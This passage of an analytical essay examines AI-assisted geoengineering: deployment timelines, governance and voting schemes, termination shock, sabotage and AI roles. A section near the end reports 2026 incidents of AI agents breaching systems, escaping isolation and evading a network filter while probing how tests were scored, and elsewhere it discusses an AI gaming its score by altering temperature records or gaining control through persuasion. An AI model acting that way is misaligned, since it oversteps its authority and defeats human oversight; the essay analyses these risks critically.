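The dates in the table are reasoned estimates of when each method could work at scale, and no source gives them. The fast column assumes that AI that can run engineering projects and control robots arrives in 2030, that governments order the work immediately and waive civil certification, and that industry then grows on Binder's schedule. It also assumes that carbon capture by machines doubles every six months from today's tiny base.

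The slow column assumes that such AI arrives in 2045, the 75th percentile of the Metaculus forecasts, and that approvals and construction still take about as long as they do now. For carbon removal, it assumes that capacity keeps doubling about every four years, as it did between 2023 and 2025. Both columns assume that work on the other methods starts only when the AI arrives. But a government that ordered the aircraft for SAI today could probably have a fleet by the early 2040s with human engineers alone.

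| Means of control | What people or robots must build | Fast date | Slow date | Physical delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAI, about 1 °C of cooling | About 500 high-altitude aircraft, airfields, sulfur supply | 2035 | 2060 | A year or so for the layer to thin after a cut; several years for the surface to respond |
| Marine cloud brightening in one region | Spray ships, reliable nozzles, cloud monitoring | 2034 | 2055 | Days for the salt to wash out; suitable clouds come only in some seasons |
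| Removing 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year | Filters, about 3 TW of energy, pipelines, wells | 2042 | 2075 or later | 60 to 150 years of operation to reach 350 ppm |
| Sunshade that dims the Sun by 1% | At least 11 million tonnes of film, and launchers | 2045 | After 2100 | Several years for the surface to respond |
| Weakening a chosen cyclone | Instruments throughout the storm, a way to block evaporation | 2040 | Possibly never | Two to three weeks of forecast at most; years of storms to prove that it works |
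| Gene drive against one insect | A tested strain and breeding sites | 2032 | 2055 | Ten or so generations, about a year for mosquitoes |
| Carbon-storing trees on a quarter of forest land | A tested tree, nurseries, about a trillion seedlings | 2050 | 2100 | Decades of growth |

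## Who would set the target, and who would allow it

The fast timetable assumes that governments order the hardware at once. But first, someone would have to choose a target, and everyone else would have to accept it or be unable to stop it.

### Why no calculation gives the right temperature

Climate models can estimate what the world would be like at 1 °C or 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. They can't show which is better, because each temperature helps some people and harms others. In 2015 the economist Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated from past records that a country's economy does best at an average temperature of about 13 °C. Russia is much colder than that and India much hotter, so if the estimate is right, a degree of cooling would help India's economy and hurt Russia's.

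Anyone who adds up the gains and losses has to decide how to count them. A loss of 1% of national income is about $270 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Bangladesh. The American loss is 60 times as large in dollars, but only twice as many people lose 1% of their income.

The same difficulty arises between generations. Suppose sea level rise will cause $1 trillion of damage a hundred years from now. An economist who discounts future losses by 1% a year would pay up to $370 billion today to prevent it, while one who discounts by 5% would pay up to $7.6 billion. The discount rate depends partly on a forecast of how much richer people will become and partly on how much people alive now should care about people who aren't born yet, which data can't settle.

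A government couldn't choose a temperature without also changing rainfall. Lazard (2026) points out in *Planetary Power* that, for some regions, models differ on whether reflecting sunlight would increase or decrease rainfall. Crawford, who wants a thermostat for the planet, asks in his chapter how people could ever agree on its setting. He mentions that communities have learned to share water systems, but leaves the political problem unsolved.

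### The country that wants the most cooling

Cutting emissions suffers from free riding, since every country would like the others to pay. Reflecting sunlight is so cheap that it has the opposite problem. The country that wants the most cooling can provide it on its own, and all the others have to live with the result. Weitzman (2015) called this the "free driver" problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*.

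In Weitzman's model, each country prefers some amount of cooling *x*, and the world gets an amount *y*. Too much cooling hurts more than too little. He suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", a ratio of three to one, so a person's loss is

3 × (*y* − *x*) if *y* is more than *x*, and *x* − *y* if it is less.

In a hypothetical world of three countries, a cold one with 20% of the population wants no cooling, a temperate one with 50% wants 0.5 °C of cooling, and a hot one with 30% wants 1.5 °C. The table multiplies each country's loss by its share of the population.

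| Cooling | Cold country | Temperate country | Hot country | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 °C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 °C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 °C | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0 | 2.40 |

If the countries act separately, the hot country releases particles until it gets the 1.5 °C it wants. Nobody can remove the particles, so the result is the worst outcome in the table, four times as bad as the best.

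Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which raising the amount of cooling takes three-quarters of the world's people and lowering it takes only a quarter. The temperate and hot countries together have 80% of the votes, enough to raise cooling from zero to 0.5 °C. The hot country can't raise it further alone, and the cold country, with 20%, can't lower it. Weitzman proved that, in his model, a three-quarters rule always minimizes total loss if overshooting is three times as bad as undershooting.

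The answer still depends on numbers that somebody has to choose, because climate science can't determine them. In this example, the best amount of cooling drops to none if overshooting is five times as bad as undershooting instead of three, or if each country counts equally, whatever its population. Weitzman called his proposal naive because it assumes that everyone weighs overshooting against undershooting in the same ratio and that countries would obey binding votes, which they have rarely done. Its attraction is that nobody has to agree on who pays, which is usually what makes climate negotiations fail.

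### Who could act alone

Weitzman thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could cool the planet if nobody opposed it. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) examined how opposition would change this. They considered a programme to cool the world by 1 °C by 2050, which they regard as reckless but use as an outer limit.

Only about ten countries have the aerospace industry to build the aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Japan, Canada, France, Germany and the UK. Manufacturers there depend so heavily on their home governments that none would build such a fleet against its government's wishes. The operator would also need secure airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Six of the ten countries have them today, and India's position may be good enough. Horton and colleagues conclude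 that only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition, and that either could stop the other eight.

The historical evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, but France carried on until 1974 and China until 1980, so superpowers don't always get their way with smaller powers. However, a cooling programme has to fly every day for decades, so its opponents have much longer to apply sanctions or harsher measures than they do with a bomb test, which is over in a moment.

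Others have also become skeptical of the idea of a lone rogue. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. According to SRM360's *Unilateral deployment*, even powerful countries face constraints that weaken the incentive to act alone. Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, considered whether private individuals might carry out solar geoengineering with many small balloons. At 2 kilograms of SO2 per balloon, though, cooling the world by about 0.1 °C would take 500 million launches a year.

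A "free driver", a country that starts cooling the planet on its own, is a worry mainly if it is the United States or China. But a smaller, slower programme, or one that cools only the polar regions, needs less than Horton and colleagues assumed, so more countries could manage it.

### Counter-geoengineering

A country that dislikes the cooling might try to undo it. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, distinguish between releasing something that warms the planet and neutralising the cooling particles. An example of neutralising them, from a London School of Economics summary, is injecting an alkaline substance to counteract the sulfate.

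In the example above, the cold country could answer 1.5 °C of cooling with 1.5 °C of warming. The hot country could then double its releases, and so on until one of them ran out of money. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, by Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, analyzes this conflict with game theory. The ability to counter the cooling prevents the free driver from imposing its preferred temperature, but it can lead to a "climate clash" of escalating interventions, a moratorium treaty in which everybody abstains, or cooperative cooling. A clash leaves the world worse off, cooperation leaves it better off, and a moratorium could do either. The outcome depends mainly on how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are.

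Nobody has built the means to do any of this. Warming looks harder than cooling, at least with HFC-134a, a refrigerant that is a strong greenhouse gas. Cooling by 1 W/m² would take about 8 million tonnes of SO2 a year. By a rough calculation, cancelling that cooling would take about 110 million tonnes of HFC-134a in the air, and the world makes a few hundred thousand tonnes a year. For now, Weitzman's assumption that countries can't easily reverse the free driver's choice seems right. A much larger industry could change that, and the AI-driven growth that would make cooling easy would also make retaliation easier.

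### Is the obstacle political?

In a January 2026 commentary, Friedman imagines that people spend $15 trillion on a superintelligence by 2035 and ask it how to live longer, more prosperous lives. The system tells them to stop burning fossil fuels, which will take more than $6 trillion of investment a year, and adds that they have had the plan since the early 2020s. Friedman concludes that technology companies treat climate change as an information problem when it is "a willpower problem". He would prefer a carbon tax and a better electricity grid.

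Friedman's imagined conversation is not evidence, because he wrote both sides, and he gave his machine no better plan than the research of the 2020s. He also treats willpower as fixed, but the amount a government needs depends on what the plan would cost. Far more people buy solar panels now that they are much cheaper. If a superintelligence found a filter that made carbon capture ten times cheaper, a government could capture much more carbon with the same feeble willpower.

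Still, he could point to solar geoengineering itself. It would cost roughly $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, less than 1/300 of his $6 trillion, yet nobody has done it. Lack of money can't be the reason, so politics is the obvious candidate.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines what has kept countries from cooling the climate. It estimates that cooling would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and benefit a single large country by tens of billions. Jeffrey Heninger, its main author, finds the usual explanations inadequate. Governments may fear that cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but those efforts are not what a rational planner would choose anyway. The lack of international rules doesn't explain their restraint either, because large countries often pursue their own interests where the law is unclear.

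His own explanation is that large countries won't act without outdoor experiments that measure the risks, and funding agencies rarely pay for such experiments because most climate scientists oppose the idea. When somebody does propose one, environmental groups campaign against it. Both attempts between 2010 and 2023 failed. Even publishing on the subject was taboo until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. Only one or two papers a year appeared before then, but by 2009 there were more than 50.

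Heninger also asserts that geoengineering is much less risky than continued warming. Many climate scientists would dispute that, and the dispute is part of the reason the experiments have not been done. But if he is broadly right about the chain, missing information does matter. It is missing because people decided not to collect it, so a superintelligence that offered to supply it by experiment would face opposition from the same campaigners.

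Friedman's argument is strongest for emissions, where engineers know what to build but governments won't pay for it. It is weaker for reflecting sunlight, where a government could want to help and still not know whether it would ruin somebody's harvest.

### Facts and interests

An AI could help settle disagreements that rest on mistaken beliefs. In the three-country example, suppose the temperate country wants only 0.5 °C because it fears for its monsoon, then becomes convinced by better models that 1 °C would be safe. The amount with the smallest total loss moves from 0.5 °C to 1 °C. The cold country objects as much as before, because it still wants warmth.

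Nobody knows how much of the real disagreement is of that kind. A scoping study from the Salata Institute (2024) recommended finding out something as basic as how much cooling a representative set of countries would want. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) notes that research on attitudes in the Global South, and among young and Indigenous people, is especially lacking. A superintelligence could help with surveys and with estimates of what each country stands to gain, as well as with modelling clouds.

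More knowledge might also make agreement harder. Countries that don't know whether they will win or lose have a reason to agree to share the losses. Once an accurate forecast shows that one of them will lose rain and its neighbours won't, the neighbours have less reason to share its losses.

Compensation could help settle some conflicts of interest. Suppose cooling raises the chance of drought in a region from one year in ten to one in eight. No court could decide whether the cooling caused a particular drought, but a fund could cover a fifth of the damage from every drought, because a fifth of them would not otherwise have happened. An impartial and trusted calculation of those odds would be very valuable, although confirming it would take years of observations. Whether those who benefit from the cooling would pay into the fund would again depend on their interests.

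### Persuasion and mediation

An AI might also change what people want, or help them discover what they could agree on. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system for finding agreement. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised them, and the model revised them. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

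That is encouraging, but a climate treaty would be much harder to agree on. The participants lived in one country, had little to lose and only had to endorse some wording. A delegate from a country that could lose rain answers to a government at home, and a well-drafted compromise doesn't give that government a reason to accept a drier future.

Language models can also persuade people. In another 2024 study, Thomas Costello and colleagues had about 2,200 Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This might matter here because some Americans who oppose solar geoengineering believe the chemtrails theory, which claims that airliners already spray them with chemicals.

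But an AI can persuade people of things that aren't true. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and the methods that made the models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A government deciding whether to let an AI advise its citizens on a global temperature target would have to worry about who had trained it and for what purpose.

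### The law as it stands

No treaty governs who may cool the planet, though several older agreements cover parts of the question. A Carnegie scholar said that no UN body would be responsible for the decision, so a large outdoor test would cause chaos (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

The oldest is ENMOD, the 1977 convention on environmental modification. Its members promise not to use such techniques as a weapon against each other if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. It expressly does not restrict peaceful uses, so a government that cooled the planet to help its own farmers and accidentally caused a drought in a neighbouring country would probably not be breaking it.

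The London Protocol governs dumping at sea. In 2013 its members adopted an amendment that would regulate marine geoengineering, beginning with iron fertilisation, and would allow only genuine research. By the end of 2025, too few members had accepted the amendment for it to take effect. It does not cover aircraft in the stratosphere.

The closest thing to a general rule is a non-binding text that members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on in 2010. In it, they invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that might harm biodiversity goes ahead without adequate scientific grounds, with an exception for small, controlled studies. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes the text as a de facto moratorium on large-scale use, but the wording is softer than that. The United States never ratified the convention.

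Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly for an assessment of geoengineering in 2019 and for an expert group in 2024, but withdrew both proposals when governments couldn't agree. In January 2022 a group of academics proposed a non-use agreement, under which governments would not fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents for it or deploy it. Hundreds of researchers have signed the proposal, but it doesn't bind governments. The EU called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026).

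Some American states have gone further than any of these bodies. Tennessee banned the release of substances meant to change the weather, temperature or sunlight in 2024. Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025, and offenders in Florida can face five years in prison. *Bipartisan Backlash Against Geoengineering and Carbon Removal in the United States* (McBride, 2025) describes resistance from both parties, which extends to machines that capture carbon dioxide. A state ban can stop a launch within the state, but it can't keep out particles released over the Pacific.

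### Research in late 2026

Funding for research on cooling the climate is arriving faster than rules to govern it. In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, committed about £57 million to 21 projects on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. ARIA also funds work on governance. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young), co-written by an ARIA-funded political scientist, argues that researchers should plan for rivalry between states as well as cooperation.

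Stardust, the company designing silica and calcite particles, is the largest private effort. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, from the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, calls Stardust's $60 million funding round of October 2025 the biggest ever for a company in the field. The investors include Lowercarbon Capital, which led the round, and the Agnelli family's holding company, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). According to IO+, Stardust planned its first outdoor tests for as early as April 2026. The company published its own rules for the field in April 2026.

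Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University, who helped design the feedback algorithm for simulated cooling, said in IO+ that Stardust is moving too fast and is too secretive about its materials, much as other critics have. The German Heinrich Böll Foundation asks in *Who funds and who pays* (2026) whose interests the new money serves. Both objections would be stronger against a private company that owned a superintelligence as well as the particles.

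Even so, the mood among researchers has shifted. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day meeting in Reykjavik in October 2026 that drew more than 250 people from six continents, though it reports that the field is still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. If AI Impacts was right that blocking research prevents deployment, the barrier to deployment is now lower than in 2023.

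### Adviser, operator or independent actor

How much authority an AI would need depends on its role. As an adviser, it would predict the effects of each option and leave the choice to governments. This is close to what Ng proposes, and it requires no new law. But people would need to be able to check the advice, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Rival governments would presumably consult rival systems, which would make checking easier unless all the systems had learned the same mistakes from the same climate models.

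An AI acting as operator would run the aircraft within limits people set. Many countries already divide authority over monetary policy this way, with the government setting an inflation target and the central bank choosing the interest rate. The AI's mandate would have to specify the target, the largest change allowed in a year, ceilings on ozone loss and stratospheric heating like those Waxman and colleagues propose, and who can order a halt. An assembly like Weitzman's could vote on the target. No such assembly exists, so the AI would have to either wait for a treaty that governments have so far failed to write or work for one country.

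There is little reason to let a machine control stratospheric cooling autonomously, because the simulated controllers adjust the dose once a year, which leaves months for a committee to approve each change. The case for autonomy is stronger for steering cyclones, since Sawada's simulated controller acted every hour, but the evidence that control works is weakest there. Musk wants his satellites to make the decisions for global temperature, and he hasn't explained what that would gain.

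An AI that acted on its own authority would choose the target. Lovelock predicted something like this and trusted the machines' self-interest. The machine would need values to decide how to weigh overshoot against undershoot and what discount rate to use, and most people would have had no say in those values. Deadlock among governments and the machine's lack of a country could be arguments for letting it choose, but they wouldn't settle those questions.

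In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined governments asking an AI to make the oceans less acidic, while insisting that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The AI finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Russell concludes that machines should be unsure what people want, and so should ask first and let people switch them off. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about superintelligence, also want people to limit the power of AI systems, however capable they become.

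### Why it would be hard to do in secret

An independent actor would have to be strong enough to defy the United States and China, or hide what it was doing. Hiding a long programme of stratospheric cooling looks close to impossible. Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* describes a plan that starts with eight purpose-built aircraft and grows to just under 100 by its fifteenth year, when they would fly more than 60,000 missions a year. That is about 165 flights a day from tropical airfields, by aircraft that have no other use. The researchers behind the plan said it should not feed fears of a secret programme.

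The particles would also reveal the operation. A million tonnes of SO2 a year would keep well over a million tonnes of droplets in the stratosphere, which normally holds a few hundred thousand, and satellites already monitor them. Putting the sulfur in ordinary jet fuel would avoid the need for special aircraft, but airliners fly too low for the sulfur to stay up. A clever controller might disguise the first few months of flights, but it would have to keep up the pretence for decades while the cooling itself provided evidence of what it was doing.

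Persuasion would be an easier way to reach the same end. An AI that convinced one superpower's leaders would have their fleet, airfields and protection, and it could work openly as long as it officially remained an adviser. Enforcing the limit between advising and ruling would therefore be harder than policing airfields.

Living things are also much easier to deploy in secret, since a few people might need to release a gene drive or a self-spreading microbe only once.

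## How a controlled climate could fail

If the flights that kept the planet cool stopped suddenly, the warming they had hidden would come back much faster than it had built up. Climate scientists call this a termination shock.

### How fast the warming would return

Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that a shock would occur only if the programme was masking a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months.

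They work out how much is "a lot" from the way climate models respond to a sudden change in forcing. About a quarter of the eventual temperature change arrives within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. They suggest a limit of 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade, about the fastest rate expected if the world cuts emissions deeply. A programme that masked 0.4 °C of warming or less could therefore stop overnight without exceeding the limit. The table applies the same rule to larger programmes.

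| Warming hidden | Extra warming in the decade after a sudden stop | Time needed to phase out at 0.2 °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 °C | 0.2 °C | 20 years |
| 1 °C | 0.5 °C | 50 years |
| 2 °C | 1 °C | 100 years |
| 4.5 °C (GLENS in 2100) | 2.3 °C | 225 years |

Continuing emissions would add to these figures. *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management (termination effect)* (Jones et al., 2013) compared simulations from 11 climate models in which solar radiation management offset rising carbon dioxide for 50 years and then stopped. The models largely agreed that land and high latitudes would warm fastest, but much less on where rainfall would change.

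The particles provide some protection against interruptions, because 98% of them remain after a week, 92% after a month and about half after eight months. If a programme that hides 1.5 °C of warming stopped completely, the world would be roughly 0.03 °C warmer after three months, 0.07 °C after six and 0.17 °C after a year, based on this decay and Parker and Irvine's response times. Global temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year, so if the operator restarted within six months, the interruption would probably not be visible in the global average. SRM360's *What is termination shock?* gives an earthquake that damages some of the infrastructure as an example of damage that could be repaired quickly enough. Marine cloud brightening could be interrupted for only weeks, because the salt washes out in days.

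The loss of cooling particles has already caused warming on a small scale. *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* describes how quickly warming resumed in the Arctic after Pinatubo's particles thinned. In 2020, new fuel rules cut sulfur dioxide emissions from international shipping by about 80%. *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this added 0.2 W/m² of heating averaged over the oceans. That is about 0.14 W/m² over the whole globe, enough for roughly 0.1 °C of eventual warming in Soldatenko and Yusupov's simple model. The change was too small to count as a shock by Parker and Irvine's definition.

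### Backup aircraft and double catastrophes

Everyone would have a strong reason to keep a large programme going. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) accept this in *Double Catastrophe* and ask what would happen if nobody were able to.

In their scenario, a pandemic or nuclear war kills much of the world's population and ends the flights. The survivors live mostly in isolated farming regions, where harvests shrink as fuel and fertiliser run out. They might cope with that, since people have farmed by hand for most of history, but as the particles fall out, the temperature also starts to climb by something like 2 °C a decade. Farmers no longer know which crops to plant, the scientists who could have told them are gone, and the right seed may be on another continent. Baum and colleagues call their account exploratory and say they cannot rule out human extinction.

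Parker and Irvine think backup capacity would prevent nearly all termination shocks. If several countries kept spare aircraft, any of them could restart the cooling within the months available. Opponents could end the programme only by forcing every capable country to stop. Money would rarely be the obstacle. The first year would cost $50 billion, which the United States or China could pay with less than 1% of its remaining output even after losing 70% of its economy. The Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%.

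That calculation does little to show whether pilots, fuel and spare parts would reach the airfields. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) also doubt that governments would act sensibly in a crisis. They cite an estimate that 3 billion extra doses of covid vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low.

The best counterexample to the backup argument in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* is a solar storm like that of 1859. It could disable power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics for months or longer, and a spare fleet would be exposed to the same storm. Published estimates of the chance of such a storm over about a decade range from 0.46% to 20.3%. If the chance stayed constant, it would be about 5% to 90% over a century. The paper also cites a model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war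 between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. Not every such event would end the cooling for good, but small yearly risks add up over a long programme. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, assumes a constant yearly chance of a permanent stop. At 0.1% a year, the chance would reach about 10% over a century. The cooling might have to last that long, because machines might need 60 to 150 years to bring carbon dioxide back to 350 ppm.

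Parker and Irvine agree that a global calamity could stop the flights. They add that it would also disrupt farming and medicine, which nobody considers a reason to avoid depending on either. So the remaining disagreement is about how much worse the returning warming would make an already enormous disaster.

Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, considers the risk of termination shock overstated. He estimates the environmental risk that climate change poses to humanity's survival at from under 1% to 3.5%, a risk SAI would remove. He worries more about states going to war over the cooling, a risk he finds very hard to quantify.

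Suppose SAI removes a 1% risk of permanent collapse, and there is a 10% chance that an unrelated disaster ends the programme. Ignoring the risk of war over the cooling, SAI then lowers the total risk only if the returning warming turns the disaster into a permanent collapse in fewer than one in ten cases. Nobody has a good estimate of that fraction. A world without SAI would also be hot when the disaster struck, but its farmers would have had longer to adapt.

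Tang and Kemp recommend a thin layer of particles and a mix of methods, and point out that solar storms don't damage trees. A thin layer would largely avoid the problem, but a programme limited to 0.4 °C of cooling would do much less than most advocates of climate control want.

### When the thermostat works and the rain fails

A controller can also fail while meeting its target exactly. Suppose greenhouse gases add 3 W/m² everywhere, and the controller's only target is the global mean temperature. Most of its aircraft fly from northern airfields, so the particle layer is thicker in the north. The table uses Soldatenko and Yusupov's figure of 1.33 W/m² per degree and leaves out heat flow between the hemispheres.

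| | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere | Global mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing | +3 W/m² | +3 W/m² | +3 W/m² |
| Reflected sunlight | −4 W/m² | −2 W/m² | −3 W/m² |
| Net forcing | −1 W/m² | +1 W/m² | 0 |
| Temperature error | −0.75 °C | +0.75 °C | 0 |

The controller measures no error, so it changes nothing, but the tropical rain belt moves towards the warmer south. If the effect that Waxman and colleagues estimate stays proportional, a difference of 2 W/m² would move the belt about 220 kilometres and weaken monsoon rain by 7%. In the Sahel, the dry strip south of the Sahara, yearly rainfall drops by about 1 millimetre for every kilometre northwards. A town that used to get 500 millimetres a year would get about 280, too little for a reliable millet harvest.

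Volcanoes provide some evidence for this. In 2013 Jim Haywood and colleagues reported that three of the four driest Sahel summers between 1900 and 2010 followed large eruptions in the northern hemisphere.

Kravitz and colleagues' algorithm would detect this fault because it also tracks the temperature difference between the hemispheres. But it would miss a monsoon that weakened because the particles had heated the stratosphere, since surface temperatures could still be on target.

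A temperature target also leaves out other things people care about. *Solar geoengineering could redistribute malaria risk in developing countries* compares two simulated programmes that hold the temperature at its 2020 level. Cooling the tropics could protect people in the highlands of East Africa from malaria, but increase transmission in lowland Africa and southern Asia, where unchecked warming would make some places too hot for the disease to spread well. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*, an assessment for the United Nations Environment Programme, lists ultraviolet light at the surface and ozone in the lower air among the things a strong SAI programme could change. A controller could monitor all of these, but it has too few independent levers to keep them all where people want them.

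### Wrong models and shared models

A controller tuned for ordinary conditions may respond badly to a rare event. Suppose particles from an eruption like Pinatubo's reflect 3 W/m² of sunlight in the first year, and a little over a third as much each year as the year before. In Soldatenko and Yusupov's model, the planet cools by 0.4 °C, and the yearly feedback rule correctly cuts the releases. But the rule keeps a running total of past errors, so it holds the releases down long after the particles have gone. Nine years after the eruption, the planet is 0.2 °C too warm.

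A better controller would detect the eruption and ignore those years. Tang and Kemp cite work suggesting that it should cut releases within weeks and perhaps increase them in the opposite hemisphere. Programmers can write rules for eruptions because they have seen many, but for an event that occurs only in a warm world with a permanent particle layer, they would need a model to predict it first.

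Climate models already give different results for a controlled climate. When researchers took a release schedule designed in one American model to hold warming at 2 °C and ran it in another, the second model cooled too much and its tropical rain belt moved north. According to *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects* (2026), earlier comparisons also found large differences in the effects on ozone and regional rainfall. The paper's own simulations used the same particle layer in five models, and all five showed ozone loss over the first three decades. Using one layer makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves out any differences in how the layer would form.

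When climate models disagree, an operator can tell that something is uncertain. Governments would lose that warning if they all adopted the best available model. If three advisers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous side effect and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If all three learned from the same climate model, they could all miss it one time in ten. A backup fleet that runs on the same software as the main one has the same weakness, since a fault that grounds one would ground both.

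### Sabotage

Destroying the aircraft would be difficult, because a large programme would use hundreds of them at many airfields, but Parker and Irvine think a cyberattack might disable them all at once. Tang and Kemp add that the attacker could be an insider, as in 2000, when a disgruntled former worker interfered with a sewage system in Maroochy, Australia. They also point to the 2021 attack on an American fuel pipeline, whose operator paid about $5 million to get it running again.

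Everyone would notice if the flights stopped, and operators would have months to restore them. An attack on the measurements could do more harm because it might go unnoticed. The controller corrects any departure from the target temperature that it measures, even a false one. If someone altered the temperature record so that it drifted upwards by 0.02 °C a year, the controller would gradually cool the planet to compensate. After ten years, the recorded temperature would be close to the target, but the Earth would be nearly 0.2 °C too cold. The best defence is for several organisations, preferably ones that don't trust each other, to keep separate records with different instruments.

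### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026 AI systems did things that nobody had authorised. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

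These incidents show that instructions and isolation do not reliably keep agents within their limits. The agents' interest in the scoring is especially relevant to climate control, because a controller scored on the recorded temperature could improve its score by changing the record. This would have the same effect as the sabotage described above.

The incidents don't show that an AI could take over a fleet of aircraft. The agents worked on computer networks, where they could act within seconds, and several of the tests were designed to measure hacking. The incidents also don't show that the systems were hostile or had long-term plans of their own.

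Physical delays would give people more time to respond. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended. A week without flights would thin the particle layer by about 2%, and a week of twice as many flights would thicken it by about the same amount. Ground crews would also notice if fuel use doubled. An agent that steered a cyclone hour by hour or released a self-spreading organism would leave people much less time to step in.

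### A system with aims of its own

A superintelligence might also control the climate for purposes that people don't share. Lovelock was optimistic about this because he believed that machines would need a cool planet too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers don't know how to give a superintelligence exactly the aims they intend, and that more energy and materials would help it achieve almost any other aim. A system that didn't care about people would keep building power plants and factories until it couldn't get rid of heat fast enough to build more.

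The table shows the resulting waste heat. Every 510 terawatts (TW) of energy use adds about 1 W/m², averaged over the Earth's surface.

| Energy use | Heat released | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Today's 20 TW | 0.04 W/m² | 1% of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide |
| 100 times today's | 3.9 W/m² | About the same as doubled carbon dioxide |
| 1,000 times today's | 39 W/m² | A sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
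| 10,000 times today's | 390 W/m² | More than all the sunlight the Earth absorbs |

A hundredfold increase in energy use would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, going by the usual estimate for doubled carbon dioxide. That increase would take about 230 years if energy use grew by 2% a year, or less than seven if it doubled every year. An increase of around a thousandfold might put the oceans at risk. On some calculations, a warm, wet atmosphere can radiate only about 280 W/m² to space, and the Earth already radiates about 240. If the Earth gained heat faster than it could radiate it, the oceans would begin to boil away.

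Yudkowsky and Soares are right that unlimited energy use on Earth would make the planet uninhabitable. The argument applies mainly to nuclear power, including fusion, and to energy beamed down from space, since solar panels on the ground add much less heat.

A system that wanted vast amounts of energy would also have a good reason to leave Earth, which intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A space-based system could spare the planet and give up very little energy. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that being able to give something up easily isn't a reason to do it, just as billionaires don't hand over a tiny share of their fortunes to anyone who asks. This is a reason not to rely on being spared, but it doesn't show what a particular system would want.

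Machines that stayed on Earth could offset some of their own heat by reflecting sunlight. At a hundred times today's energy use, they would need to reflect about 4 W/m² more, which is within the range simulated for SAI. At a thousand times, they would need to reflect about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, which would leave less light for crops.

Lovelock's argument also leaves open how cool the machines would need the Earth to be. Computer processors routinely run at 60 °C or more. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so 3 °C of warming would raise it by only about 1%. Self-interest would give the machines good reason to prevent the oceans from boiling, but little reason to keep the climate within the range that people and their crops depend on.
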